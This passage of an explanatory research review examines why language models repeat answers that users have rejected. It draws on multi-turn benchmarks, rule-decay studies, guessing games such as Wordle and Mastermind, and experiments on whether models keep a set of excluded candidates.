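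Models also seemed to build on their old attempts instead of starting again. Answers grew longer with each attempt, and the final ones were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the complete instruction. Even correct programs averaged 850 characters, compared with 668 when the model had all the information from the start. Laban and Hayashi attribute the extra length to assumptions the model made early and never removed.

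In the summarising task, the user supplied new documents at each turn, so citations showed which turns the model was using. After two turns, the summaries cited documents from both turns about equally. After eight, 20% of the citations were to documents from the last turn, but only 8% each were to those from the second and third, compared with 12.5% per turn in an even split. The imbalance was generally smaller in the stronger models.

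Neglecting the middle of a conversation could explain some of the cases in which a model returns to a rejected answer. By the time the user rejects *Dark City*, her rejection of *The Truman Show* is in the middle of the transcript. A model that attends mainly to the first and last turns would avoid *Dark City* but might go back to *The Truman Show*. However, the simulated users only added information and never rejected an answer, so the experiment shows that models neglect documents and rely on old attempts, but it doesn't measure how often they return to rejected answers.

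### Proposals that the user rejects

In Intent-Eval, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues built for *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, users do reject something, but it is their own proposal. The benchmark has 414 tasks involving software calls, programs, database queries and maths. In one of them, a chef buys 4 bags of onions weighing 50 pounds each, at $1.50 a pound, and the model has to calculate the cost. The user gives the details over several turns, and each task has four versions:

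| Version | What happens after the user mentions the 4 bags | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | She continues with the other details | $300 |
| Neutral | She asks two questions about the role of the number of bags | $300 |
| Retained | She proposes 2 bags, then tells the model to ignore the change | $300 |
| Revised | She proposes 2 bags, then accepts the change | $150 |

The Original, Neutral and Retained versions have the same correct answer, so any difference in accuracy must come from the added messages or from chance. Across eight models, accuracy was 55.4% in the Original version, 51.0% in the Neutral one and 47.4% in the Retained one. The drop from Original to Retained was 8.06 percentage points. More than half of it also appeared in the Neutral version, where the user only asked questions, so the proposal and its rejection account for the remaining 3.63 points.

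A rejected proposal lowered scores by about 19 points for Qwen3-8B, 9 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 3 for Claude Sonnet 5, calculated from the results for each kind of task. On the software calls, Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly better after a rejected proposal than without one.

Chen and colleagues then examined tasks that a model had solved in the Original version but failed in the Retained one. The ten models made 748 such errors, and 446 of those replies (about 60%) contained the rejected proposal. In one of these tasks, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks. The user suggested changing Jairus's pay to $0.90, then said the revision didn't work for her. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway and concluded that Jairus earned $8 more, when the right answer was $6.

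The 60% probably overstates how often models acted on a rejected proposal. The check covered the whole reply, including explanations and comments in code, so a reply that mentioned the $0.90 only to dismiss it would also count. Knowing how often the rejected value appears in correct replies would help show whether it causes errors. Compared with the 60%, the figure was about 31% when the user accepted the change and the original requirement became outdated.

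The proposals resemble rejected answers in that the rejection can also apply to something the model has written. The user asks whether her suggestion makes sense, and the model replies before she rejects it. In the onion task, that reply may include the recalculated cost for 2 bags. But the model didn't suggest the change, and after the rejection it only has to return to a value the user has given. When a user rejects *The Truman Show*, by contrast, the model has to find a new answer.

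### More rejections and more turns

Chen and colleagues tested whether the damage accumulates by inserting up to four proposals about the same requirement, each of which the user rejected. For comparison, they inserted the same number of pairs of neutral questions. The table shows the combined accuracy of four models, the largest of which has 26 billion parameters.

| Pairs of messages added | Neutral questions | Rejected proposals |
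|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 1 | 44.0% | 32.2% |
| 2 | 41.5% | 27.1% |
| 3 | 40.1% | 25.9% |
| 4 | 39.5% | 26.8% |

The first rejected proposal caused about three-quarters of the drop in accuracy, and accuracy changed little after the second. One would expect later rejections to matter more if models were simply losing count of them. Perhaps a model that can be misled by a rejected proposal usually fails at the first one, so fewer correct answers remain for later proposals to affect.

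In another test, the user rejected a single proposal and then asked neutral questions. Four pairs of questions did not restore the accuracy lost after the rejection but lowered it further, from 31.4% to 28.7%. Without a rejected proposal, the same number of questions lowered accuracy by about 8 points. If the model had been losing track of the rejection as the conversation grew, accuracy should have fallen faster after a rejection, but it fell more slowly. Accuracy had less room to fall because it started lower, but the loss was still about half as large as a proportion of starting accuracy.

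### Prohibitions that weaken

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested more directly whether models follow rules less reliably as a conversation goes on. Twelve models debugged a website in scripted sessions. On the second turn, each model read a file with eight rules. Three required something, such as including an incident number in every response, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points or the word "however". At a turn between 5 and 25, which varied by session, the user asked for a long report, and a program checked it against the rules.

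In the headline result, Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of sessions where the request for the report came at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included the incident number in every session.

The detailed results are mixed, although the title suggests a general law. Mistral's compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell, from 100% to 53%, but it nearly always obeyed the bans on "however" and on writing in the first person. Gemma 4 31B broke a rule only twice across all depths, both times when Gamage had added extra material to its input. The models did not always follow requirements either. Qwen 3.5 was supposed to end each response with a fixed label, but did so in fewer than half of the sessions from the start.

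Gamage argues that the growing text draws attention away from the rules. Another possibility is that each violation encourages the next. A model that uses bullet points at turn 10 can copy its own mistake at turn 16, whereas one that includes the incident number has a correct example to copy. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment doesn't separate these explanations, and suggests a test in which the model sees a long history without violations.

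Part of the study tested whether the amount of text alone matters. Adding about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of cloud-computing tools increased violations in Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. Replacing them with equally long descriptions of bland monitoring tools produced 38% of that increase in Gemini and none in Llama. In these two models, the content of the extra text mattered more than its length.

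A rejected answer is also a prohibition, so it might weaken in the same way. The ban on bullet points is probably the closest comparison, because the model would normally use bullet points, just as it would normally name *The Truman Show*. However, that ban applies to every reply, while a rejected film matters only when the model is about to name a film.

### Missing, unused or outweighed

When a model returns to an answer from much earlier, the rejection may be missing from the text it received. Once a conversation outgrows the context window, the software has to leave something out, and it may drop the oldest turns or replace them with a summary. If it drops both the answer and the rejection, the model has no record of either and will probably favour the same answer again. A summary can cause a less obvious problem by keeping only part of this information. "The user has rejected two films"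 omits the titles, and "Films discussed so far: *The Truman Show*, *Dark City*" gives the model two titles to copy without recording that the user rejected them.

An ordinary chat rarely gets this long. At 500 tokens per exchange, a 128,000-token window holds about 256 exchanges. Agents can fill it much sooner because they read files and error logs, but even Gamage's sessions peaked at about 35,000 tokens, well within the models' limits. Laban and Hayashi, Chen and colleagues, and Gamage all tested models whose rules or earlier messages were still in the transcript, so their results don't measure losses from truncation or summaries.

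If the rejection is still in the transcript, the model may fail to use it, or may use it and still rank the old answer first. Gumaan's comparison, which replaces the rejection with a neutral message, can distinguish these cases. If *The Truman Show* is just as likely with either message, the model isn't using the rejection. If the rejection makes the film less likely but leaves it the top candidate, the model is using the rejection, but other influences outweigh it.

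A rougher version of this test is to restate the relevant information at the end of a conversation. In four tasks, Laban and Hayashi added a last message that listed everything the user had revealed. GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6, so part of the problem was that it hadn't used information already in the transcript. But it scored 90.9 when it got the same kind of list without the earlier conversation. Missing or distant information can't explain the remaining 14-point gap. The earlier turns, including the model's own attempts, most likely caused it.

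Tack and colleagues found something similar with GPT 5.5 on database queries. After the task had changed twice, restating the user's current request at every turn raised accuracy from 65% to 75%. Accuracy with a single message was 80%. Neither experiment involved a rejected answer, so the proportions may differ when a user says "no".

### Why length can't explain early repeats

In the film conversation, the model first repeats *The Truman Show* immediately after the user rejects it. The transcript is perhaps a hundred words long at that point and ends with the rejection, so software hasn't cut the rejection off and it isn't in the middle turns, where the model might miss it. A model that fails here would probably fail in a long conversation too, for the same reasons.

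Several of the results above suggest that conversation length alone does not explain the loss of accuracy. When Laban and Hayashi split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini already became much less reliable with two. In Intent-Eval, a rejected proposal lowered accuracy by 7.52 points even when the task, proposal and rejection were all in a single message. In the longer conversations, one rejected proposal lowered accuracy by about 15 points, nearly twice as much as four pairs of neutral questions, although the questions added four times as many user messages.

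If a model repeats a rejected answer early in a conversation, the cause must be something other than length, such as a strong initial preference for that answer, copying or a weak response to the rejection. Length could still contribute when the model returns to a rejected answer at turn 20. To check, the user can open a new chat, ask the question again and reject the same answer once. If the model repeats it there too, a long conversation isn't necessary to produce the repeat.

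## What guessing games show about elimination

The rules of a guessing game define the candidates and the meaning of the feedback, so a program can check whether a guess repeats an earlier one and whether it fits the clues so far. A chat about a half-remembered film is harder to check, because nobody can list all the candidates or say exactly which ones the user's remarks exclude. In guessing games, models often make new guesses that contradict the clues.

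### A game with nine codes

In Mastermind, one player hides a row of coloured pegs and the other tries to guess it. After each guess, the guesser learns how many pegs have the right colour in the right place and how many have the right colour in the wrong place. With two positions and three colours, numbered 1 to 3, there are nine possible codes. Suppose the guesser opens with 1-1.

A player guesses 1-1 for a two-digit code in which each digit is 1, 2 or 3. If the only feedback is "wrong", eight codes remain. If the player also learns that the code contains no 1, only four remain: 2-2, 2-3, 3-2 and 3-3. That clue rules out codes the player hasn't tried, such as 1-2, as well as the rejected guess.

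A random guess from all nine codes is right one time in nine. Avoiding the rejected code improves this to one in eight, and using the whole clue improves it to one in four. Avoiding the rejected code helps little here because all the codes are equally likely. It helps much more when a model strongly favours one wrong answer, as in the earlier example where the answer had a probability of 0.93.

A guess that the clues rule out can still be useful. The code can't be 1-2, but guessing it would split the four remaining codes as finely as guessing 2-3. People use this strategy in Wordle, where players have six tries to find a hidden five-letter word and learn after each guess which letters are in the right place, elsewhere in the word or absent. In *Strategic Insights in Human and Large Language Model Tactics*, Rikters and Reinsone (2024) analysed two years of a Latvian version. Roughly 8–10%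 of players chose a second word that shared no letters with their first, to test as many letters as possible. Repeating a guess provides no new information if the feedback is reliable.

### Repeated guesses in Wordle

Rikters and Reinsone also had seven models guess ten English words each in April 2024. They told the models not to repeat a guess and pointed out any repeats, which didn't count towards the six tries. If a model failed but had uncovered enough hints for a person to find the word, they combined the hints in a single prompt and gave the model one more try.

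| Model | Words found in six tries | Further words found from combined hints | Repeated guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Advanced | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0 | 0 | 13 |

Rikters and Reinsone conclude that repeats were rare except in the Llama models, which produced 25 of the 35 repeats. Llama 3 70B found none of the words, so it presumably used all 60 tries. Its 13 repeats would then be about 18% of its replies, far more than chance would produce with thousands of five-letter words to choose from.

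Claude never repeated a guess but found only one word in six tries. It found six more when the researchers combined the hints, for example by asking for a word that contains a D and has E second, A third and H last. So Claude could produce these words but had trouble combining the clues over several turns. The last prompt did some of the combining for it and also gave it an extra try.

These models are now old, and the test used only ten words. But the results for Claude show that a model can never repeat a rejected guess and still be bad at elimination.

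### When the model reads the clue correctly

Chalamalasetti, Götze and colleagues (2023), in *clembench*, tested nine earlier models on 30 Wordle words with greedy decoding. GPT-4 found seven of the words (23%), GPT-3 found one, and the other models found none.

The models had to explain every guess, and the researchers checked the explanations for the ten most common words. They left out opening guesses, which had no feedback to explain.

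| Judgement | GPT-3.5 (50 guesses) | GPT-4 (47 guesses) |
|---|---|---|
| Misread the feedback | 52% | 4% |
| Read it correctly but drew a wrong or incomplete conclusion | 46% | 70% |
| Good guess | 2% | 26% |

In one game, GPT-3.5 had already tried HELLO, WORLD, HAPPY and SMILE. It then guessed GRAPE, explaining correctly that every letter of SMILE was wrong and that it hadn't guessed GRAPE before. But GRAPE was impossible, because it contains the E from SMILE and an A that earlier feedback had excluded.

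The explanations are weaker evidence about reasoning than they seem, because the required format put the guess first. GPT-3.5 had already chosen GRAPE when it described the feedback on SMILE. GPT-4's 4% shows that it could read the clues, but not that it used them to choose the next word. GPT-4 might have done better if the format had asked for the explanation first.

GPT-3.5 also opened every game with HELLO and almost always guessed WORLD next, whatever the feedback. "Hello world" is very common in programming tutorials, so WORLD was probably just the most likely continuation. Choosing it regardless of the clues is much like naming *The Truman Show* regardless of the user's objection, although WORLD isn't a repeated guess.

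Wordle also tests spelling, which is difficult for models because they write in tokens rather than letters. In the test by Rikters and Reinsone, Gemini made 13 guesses of the wrong length. A model could therefore track that a letter is excluded and still fail to detect it in the next word it guesses.

### Mastermind without the spelling

In *MASTERMINDEVAL*, Golde, Haller and colleagues (2025) avoided the spelling problem by having models guess rows of colour names. In the interactive version, a model has up to 12 guesses and is instructed to analyse all previous feedback step by step before each one. In the deduction version, a standard algorithm plays until only one code fits the clues. The model then sees the record of that game and has one try at naming the code.

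The table shows the percentage of games solved, with the interactive result before the deduction result. Each figure comes from 100 games. The last row is a calculated baseline for a player that ignores the clues but never repeats a guess.

| Model | 2 positions, 4 colours (16 codes) | 3 positions, 5 colours (125 codes) | 4 positions, 6 colours (1,296 codes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 | 86 / 99 |
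| GPT-4o | 100 / 62 | 77 / 14 | 33 / 3 |
| Phi-4 | 85 / 50 | 52 / 12 | 30 / 3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73 / 25 | 18 / 4 | 4 / 2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 26 / 7 | 6 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Never repeats, ignores clues | 73 / 7 | 9 / 1 | 1 / 0.1 |

The baseline is high in the smallest game because 12 guesses cover most of the 16 codes. Golde and colleagues replayed any game that a model won on its first guess, so 15 codes always remain after the first guess. Eleven different guesses find the right code 11/15 of the time, or about 73%. Qwen2.5 7B scored exactly 73%, so its interactive result in this game is no evidence that it used the clues. GPT-4o won 77% of the 125-code games, where avoiding repeats alone would win only 9%, so that result is evidence that it used them.

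The smallest Qwen model probably repeated many of its guesses, although Golde and colleagues report wins rather than repeats. It scored 7% on deduction, the rate expected by chance, so it seems to have ignored the clues. Such a player's chance of winning is proportional to the number of different codes it tries. To win 26% of the time, it would need to try about four new codes (0.26 × 15 = 3.9) in its last eleven guesses. The other seven would be repeats, unless some replies contained no readable guess.

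The two versions are not directly comparable, since one allows 12 tries and the other only one. But GPT-4o's 62% on deduction in the smallest game is poor, because only one of the 16 codes fit the clues. The prompt listed every earlier guess with its feedback, so the errors can't be explained by a lost record. GPT-4o's success rate also fell towards zero as the number of clues it had to combine rose to four. It failed mainly at inference, which also explains why it did so much better with 12 tries, when it could correct a bad deduction with another guess.

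o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI that writes out long calculations before answering, shows the opposite pattern. It solved 99% of the deduction problems with 1,296 codes but only 86% of the interactive games of that size, even though it had 12 guesses and the standard algorithm never needs more than five. Its remaining difficulty was therefore probably in choosing informative guesses or in handling the longer conversation. It won 60% of interactive games with 262,144 codes and 29% with about 4.8 million. o3-mini is no longer a leading model, so its scores show that a language model can eliminate reliably in small games, but not where the limit is now.

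### Choosing from a few options

Golde and colleagues also tested elimination with multiple-choice questions that left out all earlier guesses. The model assigned each option a probability, and the most probable one counted as its choice. In games with 1,296 possible codes, Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, chose correctly 72% of the time when the wrong options were random codes. When it had to write the code itself, it succeeded in only 1% of games.

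Some of that gap is due to chance, because a model is much more likely to guess correctly from a short list. The correct code may also have looked more familiar than the random ones, because it shares colours with earlier guesses that scored well. A model could then choose it by picking the colours that appear most often in the transcript, without eliminating anything. In line with this, Phi-3.5-mini's score fell to 61% when the wrong options differed from the correct code by only one peg.

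### Twenty Questions

Twenty Questions is closer to the film conversation because the guesser has no list of candidates. In *Probing the Multi-turn Planning Capabilities of LLMs via 20 Question Games*, Zhang, Lu and Jaitly (2023) used 500 common things and 500 celebrities, with GPT-3.5 answering the questions. GPT-4 identified 31% of the things and 50% of the celebrities in the test and did much better than human players. Vicuna 7B, a small open model, identified 9% and 6%.

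Zhang and colleagues distinguish redundant questions from guesses that contradict earlier answers. In one game, Vicuna was told that the hidden item, a printer, was not a natural object. Its next two questions were whether the item was artificial and whether it was man-made. The first answer had already settled both, but a search for repeated strings would miss the redundancy because each question is worded differently. Weaker models tended to get stuck in such patterns until they lost, while stronger ones sometimes got out of them. Training Vicuna on games that GPT-3.5 had played reduced the repetition.

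GPT-4 could also lose track of what an answer implied. At each turn of a game about a guitar, the researchers asked it separately for its five most likely candidates. It listed a paper clip, then learned that the item was not made of metal. It dropped the paper clip from its next list but included it again in the one after that. Later, GPT-4 learned that the item was not used in board games, but still included dice in its next list. This is only one game, and plastic paper clips exist, but with the paper clip GPT-4 seems to have returned to a candidate that nobody had rejected by name.

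Zhang and colleagues had one model replay the last turn of another model's games, to separate the quality of the questions from the quality of the final guess. The scores below are for games in which the answer was a thing. A win scores up to 1, and slow wins score slightly less.

| Earlier turns | Last turn | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 | Vicuna 7B | 0.10 |
| Vicuna 7B | GPT-4 | 0.08 |
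| Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 7B | 0.07 |

Vicuna made poor use of GPT-4's well-chosen questions, which suggests weak inference. But GPT-4 could do little with Vicuna's questions, because they had not ruled out enough possibilities. A wrong final guess in a long conversation may therefore result from uninformative questions asked much earlier.

### Right word, wrong format

Some repeats in games happen because the model gets the format wrong. In the board game Codenames, a guesser chooses words on the board that match a one-word clue. Stephenson, Sidji and Ronval (2024), in *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models*, describe a game in which the clue was "Transparent" and Llama 3.1 chose ICE, which wasn't on the board. When the program asked for another word, Llama answered that "ICE is not an option, but SNOW is somewhat transparent". The program accepted only a single word, so it rejected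 this too, and Llama kept rephrasing the same sentence.

Llama had stopped choosing the rejected word, ICE, but it kept replying in full sentences. Stephenson and colleagues suspect that its earlier replies in the transcript made it more likely to keep using that format, which fits the evidence on copying. The model might have recovered if the program's feedback had identified the format as the problem.

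When a model made ten invalid guesses in a row, the program chose a word at random. This happened only a handful of times, but the researchers had already dropped six of their fifteen models, largely because those models kept giving invalid responses. Such loops are probably more common than the count suggests, at least in small models.

The format of the feedback can matter too. Rikters and Reinsone first gave their Wordle hints as coloured squares, and no model found even the first word. They then described each letter's result in words. A model that can't read the feedback will make impossible guesses even if its memory and inference are good.

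### From closed lists to open questions

A model that eliminates well in Mastermind may still suggest *The Truman Show* again after the user has ruled it out. In the nine-code game, it can write out every code and cross off the ones that don't fit. With films, it has to recall candidates one at a time, and those it recalls most easily may be the ones the user has already rejected.

Checking a film against a clue also takes knowledge of the film. Anyone can see whether 2-3 contains a 1, but a model can use the clue that the man was in a car only if it has learned how the hero leaves town in each candidate film. Without that information, it can neither exclude a film nor confirm it.

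The clues may be wrong as well. Mastermind's feedback is always correct, but the judge in Twenty Questions was wrong about 3% of the time. If those errors were independent, about 45% of full twenty-answer games would contain at least one, and strict elimination could then exclude the right answer. A user who may have misremembered the car is probably less reliable than that judge.

Colour codes also differ from films because a model has little reason to favour 2-3 over 3-2 before the game starts, so Mastermind hardly tests whether a model can give up an answer it strongly favours. That is the main difficulty with *The Truman Show*. GPT-3.5's tendency to follow HELLO with WORLD may be better evidence on that problem than any of the Mastermind scores.

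A poor score in a word game doesn't prove that a model would be bad at identifying a film from a user's description. When Chalamalasetti and colleagues added a crossword clue to each Wordle game, such as "pack of lions" for PRIDE, GPT-4's success rate rose from 23% to 73%. GPT-4 was bad at eliminating words by their letters but good at finding a word from its meaning, and a user who describes a film relies mostly on the second ability.

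## Whether models keep a set of excluded candidates

A person playing Mastermind can write down all the codes and cross off the ones that the clues rule out. The crossed-off codes form an *exclusion set*, which the player consults before each guess. There is little evidence that a language model keeps a similar record, even when a user rejects *The Truman Show* and the model promises to leave that film out from now on.

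### Three hypotheses

According to the *stored-set* hypothesis, the model keeps a set of rejected answers and checks every new answer against it. If so, a rejected answer should never come back, however likely the model was to give it and however many turns have passed. Restating the rejections should make no difference, because the set already contains them.

According to the *rereading* hypothesis, the model keeps no list of rejected answers and works them out from the transcript each time it replies. Its success should then depend on how clearly the user rejected an answer, where the rejection appears in the transcript and whether it is still there. The model might also avoid a rejected answer such as *Dark City* in one reply and name it in the next, because it has to search the transcript again each time.

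According to the *penalty* hypothesis, a rejection makes a candidate less likely without eliminating it. After a user rejects a film, the model may still suggest it again if its probability was high to begin with, but should almost never do so if its probability was low.

A model could get its information about rejections by rereading the conversation, then apply a penalty that makes rejected answers less likely without ruling them out. A strict stored set is incompatible with both rereading and a penalty.

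### What a penalty does to the next answer

Chen and colleagues put the penalty into a formula in *Visible but Not Avoided*, the study with the menu of 40 edits. Each candidate e has a weight w(e), which covers everything that makes the model likely to choose it apart from the penalty. The probability of choosing e is proportional to

w(e) · exp(−λ) if the transcript shows e as rejected, and w(e) if it does not.

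The number λ (lambda) is the strength of the penalty. Suppose *The Truman Show*, *Dark City* and *The Thirteenth Floor* have weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the user rejects *The Truman Show*. With λ = 1, its weight is divided by e, or about 2.7, which leaves 0.26. The three weights now add up to 0.56, so the rejected film's probability is 0.46. With λ = 3, the divisor is e³, or about 20, and the probability is 0.10. Exclusion would require a probability of zero, which no finite λ produces.

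Greedy decoding would repeat *The Truman Show* unless λ exceeded ln 3.5, or about 1.25, which would bring the film's weight below the 0.2 of *Dark City*. A sampled reply can repeat it at any λ. Even at λ = 3, if nothing else changed, there would be about a two-in-three chance that at least one of ten replies would include the film.

The penalty also makes an odd prediction about what happens when the user goes on to reject *Dark City*:

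| Penalty | *The Truman Show* after its own rejection | *The Truman Show* after she also rejects *Dark City* |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| λ = 3 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| True exclusion | 0 | 0 |

The second rejection weakens the main competitor, so *The Truman Show* becomes more likely again. A model with a constant penalty can therefore repeat a rejected answer without having lost any information about the rejections. If the user rejected all three films, the penalties would cancel out and the probabilities would go back to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

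### Numbers and words that the model has not written down

Normally, only the transcript carries over from one turn to the next, so a model would have to keep any set of excluded candidates there. Several researchers have tested whether models can nevertheless retain something they haven't written down, such as a secret number.

In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 without revealing it. In separate copies of the conversation, they then asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. If a model had settled on a number, its ten probabilities of answering "yes" would add up to 1. For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05, so these models almost always answered "no", whichever number they were asked about.

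One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085 for the range 1 to 10, close to the ideal of 1, but only because it tended to answer yes to 7. Its total was 2.18 for the range 1 to 3 and 0.08 for the range 1 to 20.

Huang and colleagues also had GPT-4o think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average and reached the end without a contradiction in only 13.5% of games. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a stored object. But when they named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings by weight, size and so on, GPT-4o still reached the end in only 27.5% of games, so most of its failures must have had some other cause.

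*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) explains why a silent choice can't persist. Suppose a model is given numbered options and told "Secretly choose one of them", and it replies "DONE". Every such run has the same transcript at that point, and the model's internal state depends only on the transcript, so nothing can distinguish a run in which it chose option 3 from one in which it chose option 7.

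In one test, two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, had to secretly choose one of ten numbered options. When they were later asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten. But they used a choice very reliably once it was in the text. When the transcript contained the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", they gave that option about 99.9% of the probability.

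Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, give a similar argument as a proof. Suppose the model is the host in Hangman, the visible pattern is "_ a _ e" and the player guesses C. The right reply is yes if the secret word is "cake" and no if it is "late". A model that sees only the transcript sees the same text in both cases, so it has the same chance of saying yes and can't always be right in both. The proof only works if the secret word varies between games, since a model that always used "cake" could play perfectly without any memory.

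They also stopped games after four turns and continued each one in several separate copies. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its secret, and in each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate that fitted the clues. To pass, a model had to confirm the secret it had revealed and deny the other candidates. Ordinary models passed in 2–26% of games across Hangman and a game where the model played a patient with a hidden illness. When the software gave the largest Qwen3 model private notes and returned them to it every turn, it passed in all 50 Hangman games. But Qwen3-32B never passed more than 20% of the illness games even with notes, so a model can have a record and still fail to use it.

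Training can hide information in a model. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examined 21 versions of a Gemma model, each trained to hint at one secret word without writing it. In 17 of them, an analysis of the model's internal activity ranked the secret word among the top four candidates for at least one pattern that the training had added. Rejecting an answer in a conversation doesn't train the model, so it can't leave this kind of trace.

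All of this counts against a private list, but the title of a rejected film and the user's "no" are both in the transcript, where the model can find them. Private memory would matter more for films that the model rules out by itself. A model might consider and reject *Pleasantville* in its hidden reasoning, and the interface might discard that reasoning after the reply. The model could then suggest *Pleasantville* on the next turn, because the transcript doesn't show that it had rejected the film.

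### Rejected edits in an optimization loop

In the most detailed test of whether models avoid rejected candidates they can see, the rejections came from a program rather than a user in conversation. Chen and colleagues had a *proposer* model improve an agent that operates phone apps by looking at screenshots and tapping numbered elements. On each turn, the proposer picked one of 40 named edits, such as enlarging the number labels or telling the agent to describe the screen before acting. The program tried the edit on 60 tasks and kept it if the agent's accuracy rose by more than two percentage points.

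The proposer had 30 turns. Its prompt listed the earlier edits with the accuracy each had achieved, whether the program had kept it, and two tasks the agent had failed. The program stored its results, so retrying a rejected edit on the same set-up always gave the same score and wasted a turn. In this experiment, a repeat means choosing an edit that the prompt shows as already rejected for the current set-up.

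Three open models served as proposers in a total of 36 loops. Each model ran 12 loops, three for each combination of two menu wordings and two history lengths. The researchers also gave the models fixed tests, or *probes*, that showed 8 or 16 rejected edits. The model favoured one of these edits, and the rest were random.

| Proposer | Repeats in probes | Repeats in its own loops |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 0 of 60 | 56 of 286 (20%) |
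| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 5 of 60 | 215 of 325 (66%) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0 of 60 | 58 of 313 (19%) |
| All three | 5 of 180 (3%) | 329 of 924 (36%) |

Random choice would have produced about 54 repeats in the probes, compared with the five observed, which suggests that Gemma and Qwen keep an exclusion set. In their own loops, however, both models chose rejected edits about as often as random choice would have. Mistral's odds of doing so were about 22 times those of random choice.

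Clutter in the history explains little of this repetition. On 360 prompts sampled from the loops, the models repeated a rejected edit 34% of the time. When the researchers deleted every history entry except the rejections that applied to the current set-up, the models still repeated a rejected edit 30% of the time.

### Old favourites

Most of the rejected edits in the probes were random, so the model had little reason to choose them anyway. In the loops, the model had picked every rejected edit itself.

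To test whether the models still preferred those edits, Chen and colleagues took 120 new prompts from the loops and removed the entire history, including the scores and the rejections. Without the history, the models chose an edit they had already tried 51% of the time, compared with 30% when it was present. Their odds of doing so were between 4 and 15 times those of random choice. The failed tests had not removed the models' preference for these edits.

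The history lowered the rate of repeats by 57 percentage points for Gemma and 36 for Qwen, but raised it by 31 for Mistral. In that model, the record of a rejection apparently promoted the edit more than it suppressed it, much as failed calls became more likely in Gumaan's small agents.

The results for two of the models, Gemma and Qwen, fit the penalty hypothesis well. Both chose rejected edits less often than chance until the program rejected one of the edits they had favoured most in the probes, and more often than chance after that. However, the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the results, and Mistral often repeated rejected edits in both cases.

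Some repeats might have been reasonable second attempts at edits that had nearly succeeded. In an earlier study of the same task, proposers repeated near misses more often than clear failures overall, but neither kind was consistently more common within individual loops. When two other models classified the reasons proposers gave for 30 repeats, they found only two or three that described the repeat as a second attempt. The most common reason was that the edit would fix one of the failed tasks in the prompt.

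That reason may not be the real cause. Removing the failed tasks from the prompt lowered the rate of repeats by 17 points on average, but replacing them with irrelevant text of about the same length lowered it by only 7. The irrelevant text brought back nearly all the repeats for Mistral, so the amount of text seems to have mattered more than its content. It brought back almost none for Qwen, where the content of the failures probably did matter.

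### Stating that an edit was rejected

If the models kept a set of excluded candidates, repeating what they had already seen shouldn't help. Chen and colleagues tested this on the same 120 prompts by adding a sentence just before the question. One version only listed the names of edits that the agent already had or that the program had rejected. A second also said that the agent already had these edits or that the program had rejected them. A third added "Do not propose any of them."

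| Sentence before the question | Rate of repeats |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| The names only | about 0.25 |
| The names and their status | 0.09 |
| The names, their status and the prohibition | 0.03 |

The history already showed which edits the program had not kept, but stating their status still cut the rate by about 16 points compared with listing the names, and the rate fell in all three models. This is hard to reconcile with a stored set of excluded candidates, but would be expected if models reread the prompt for every reply and sometimes fail to draw the right conclusion from a long record.

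The effect of the prohibition is less certain. It lowered the rate by a further five or six points, but this was not quite statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.054). Nearly all the improvement came from Mistral, and the other two models had few repeats left to prevent.

A general instruction may work much less well. In the earlier study, the researchers told proposers that the tests always gave the same result and that they must not choose rejected edits again. Over whole loops, the rate fell only from 33% to 29%. That experiment differed in several ways, so the contrast doesn't prove that naming the edits matters. But a model that has the names in one place doesn't have to extract them from the history.

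### A model that reasons before it answers

On 40 prompts from the loops, the *instruct* version of Qwen3-30B, which normally answers directly, chose a rejected edit in 18. The *thinking* version, which writes out its reasoning before answering, did so in 2. When the researchers repeated the test three times with a single service provider, the rates were 38% and 6%.

The thinking version may have done better because it could list the rejected edits in its reasoning and check its choice against the list. It used 3,896 tokens, compared with the instruct version's 107, so it had room to do this. The list would work much like an exclusion set, but only for one reply. If the interface then discarded the reasoning, the model would have to reread the conversation and rebuild the list for the next reply.

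The two versions also had different training, so the extra reasoning may not account for the whole gap. The instruct version had the same 4,000-token limit but used little of it. A better test would give one model the same prompts with and without a written check of the rejected edits.

### Why the penalty can't be read from the choices

Chen and colleagues don't claim to have found a penalty inside the models. Their formula can describe any set of choices in more than one way. Suppose a model names *The Truman Show* with probability 0.10 after a rejection, and the other two films keep their weights of 0.2 and 0.1. The film may still have a weight of 0.7 with a penalty of λ = 3, or the conversation may have lowered its weight to 0.035 with no penalty, and the model would answer the same way in either case.

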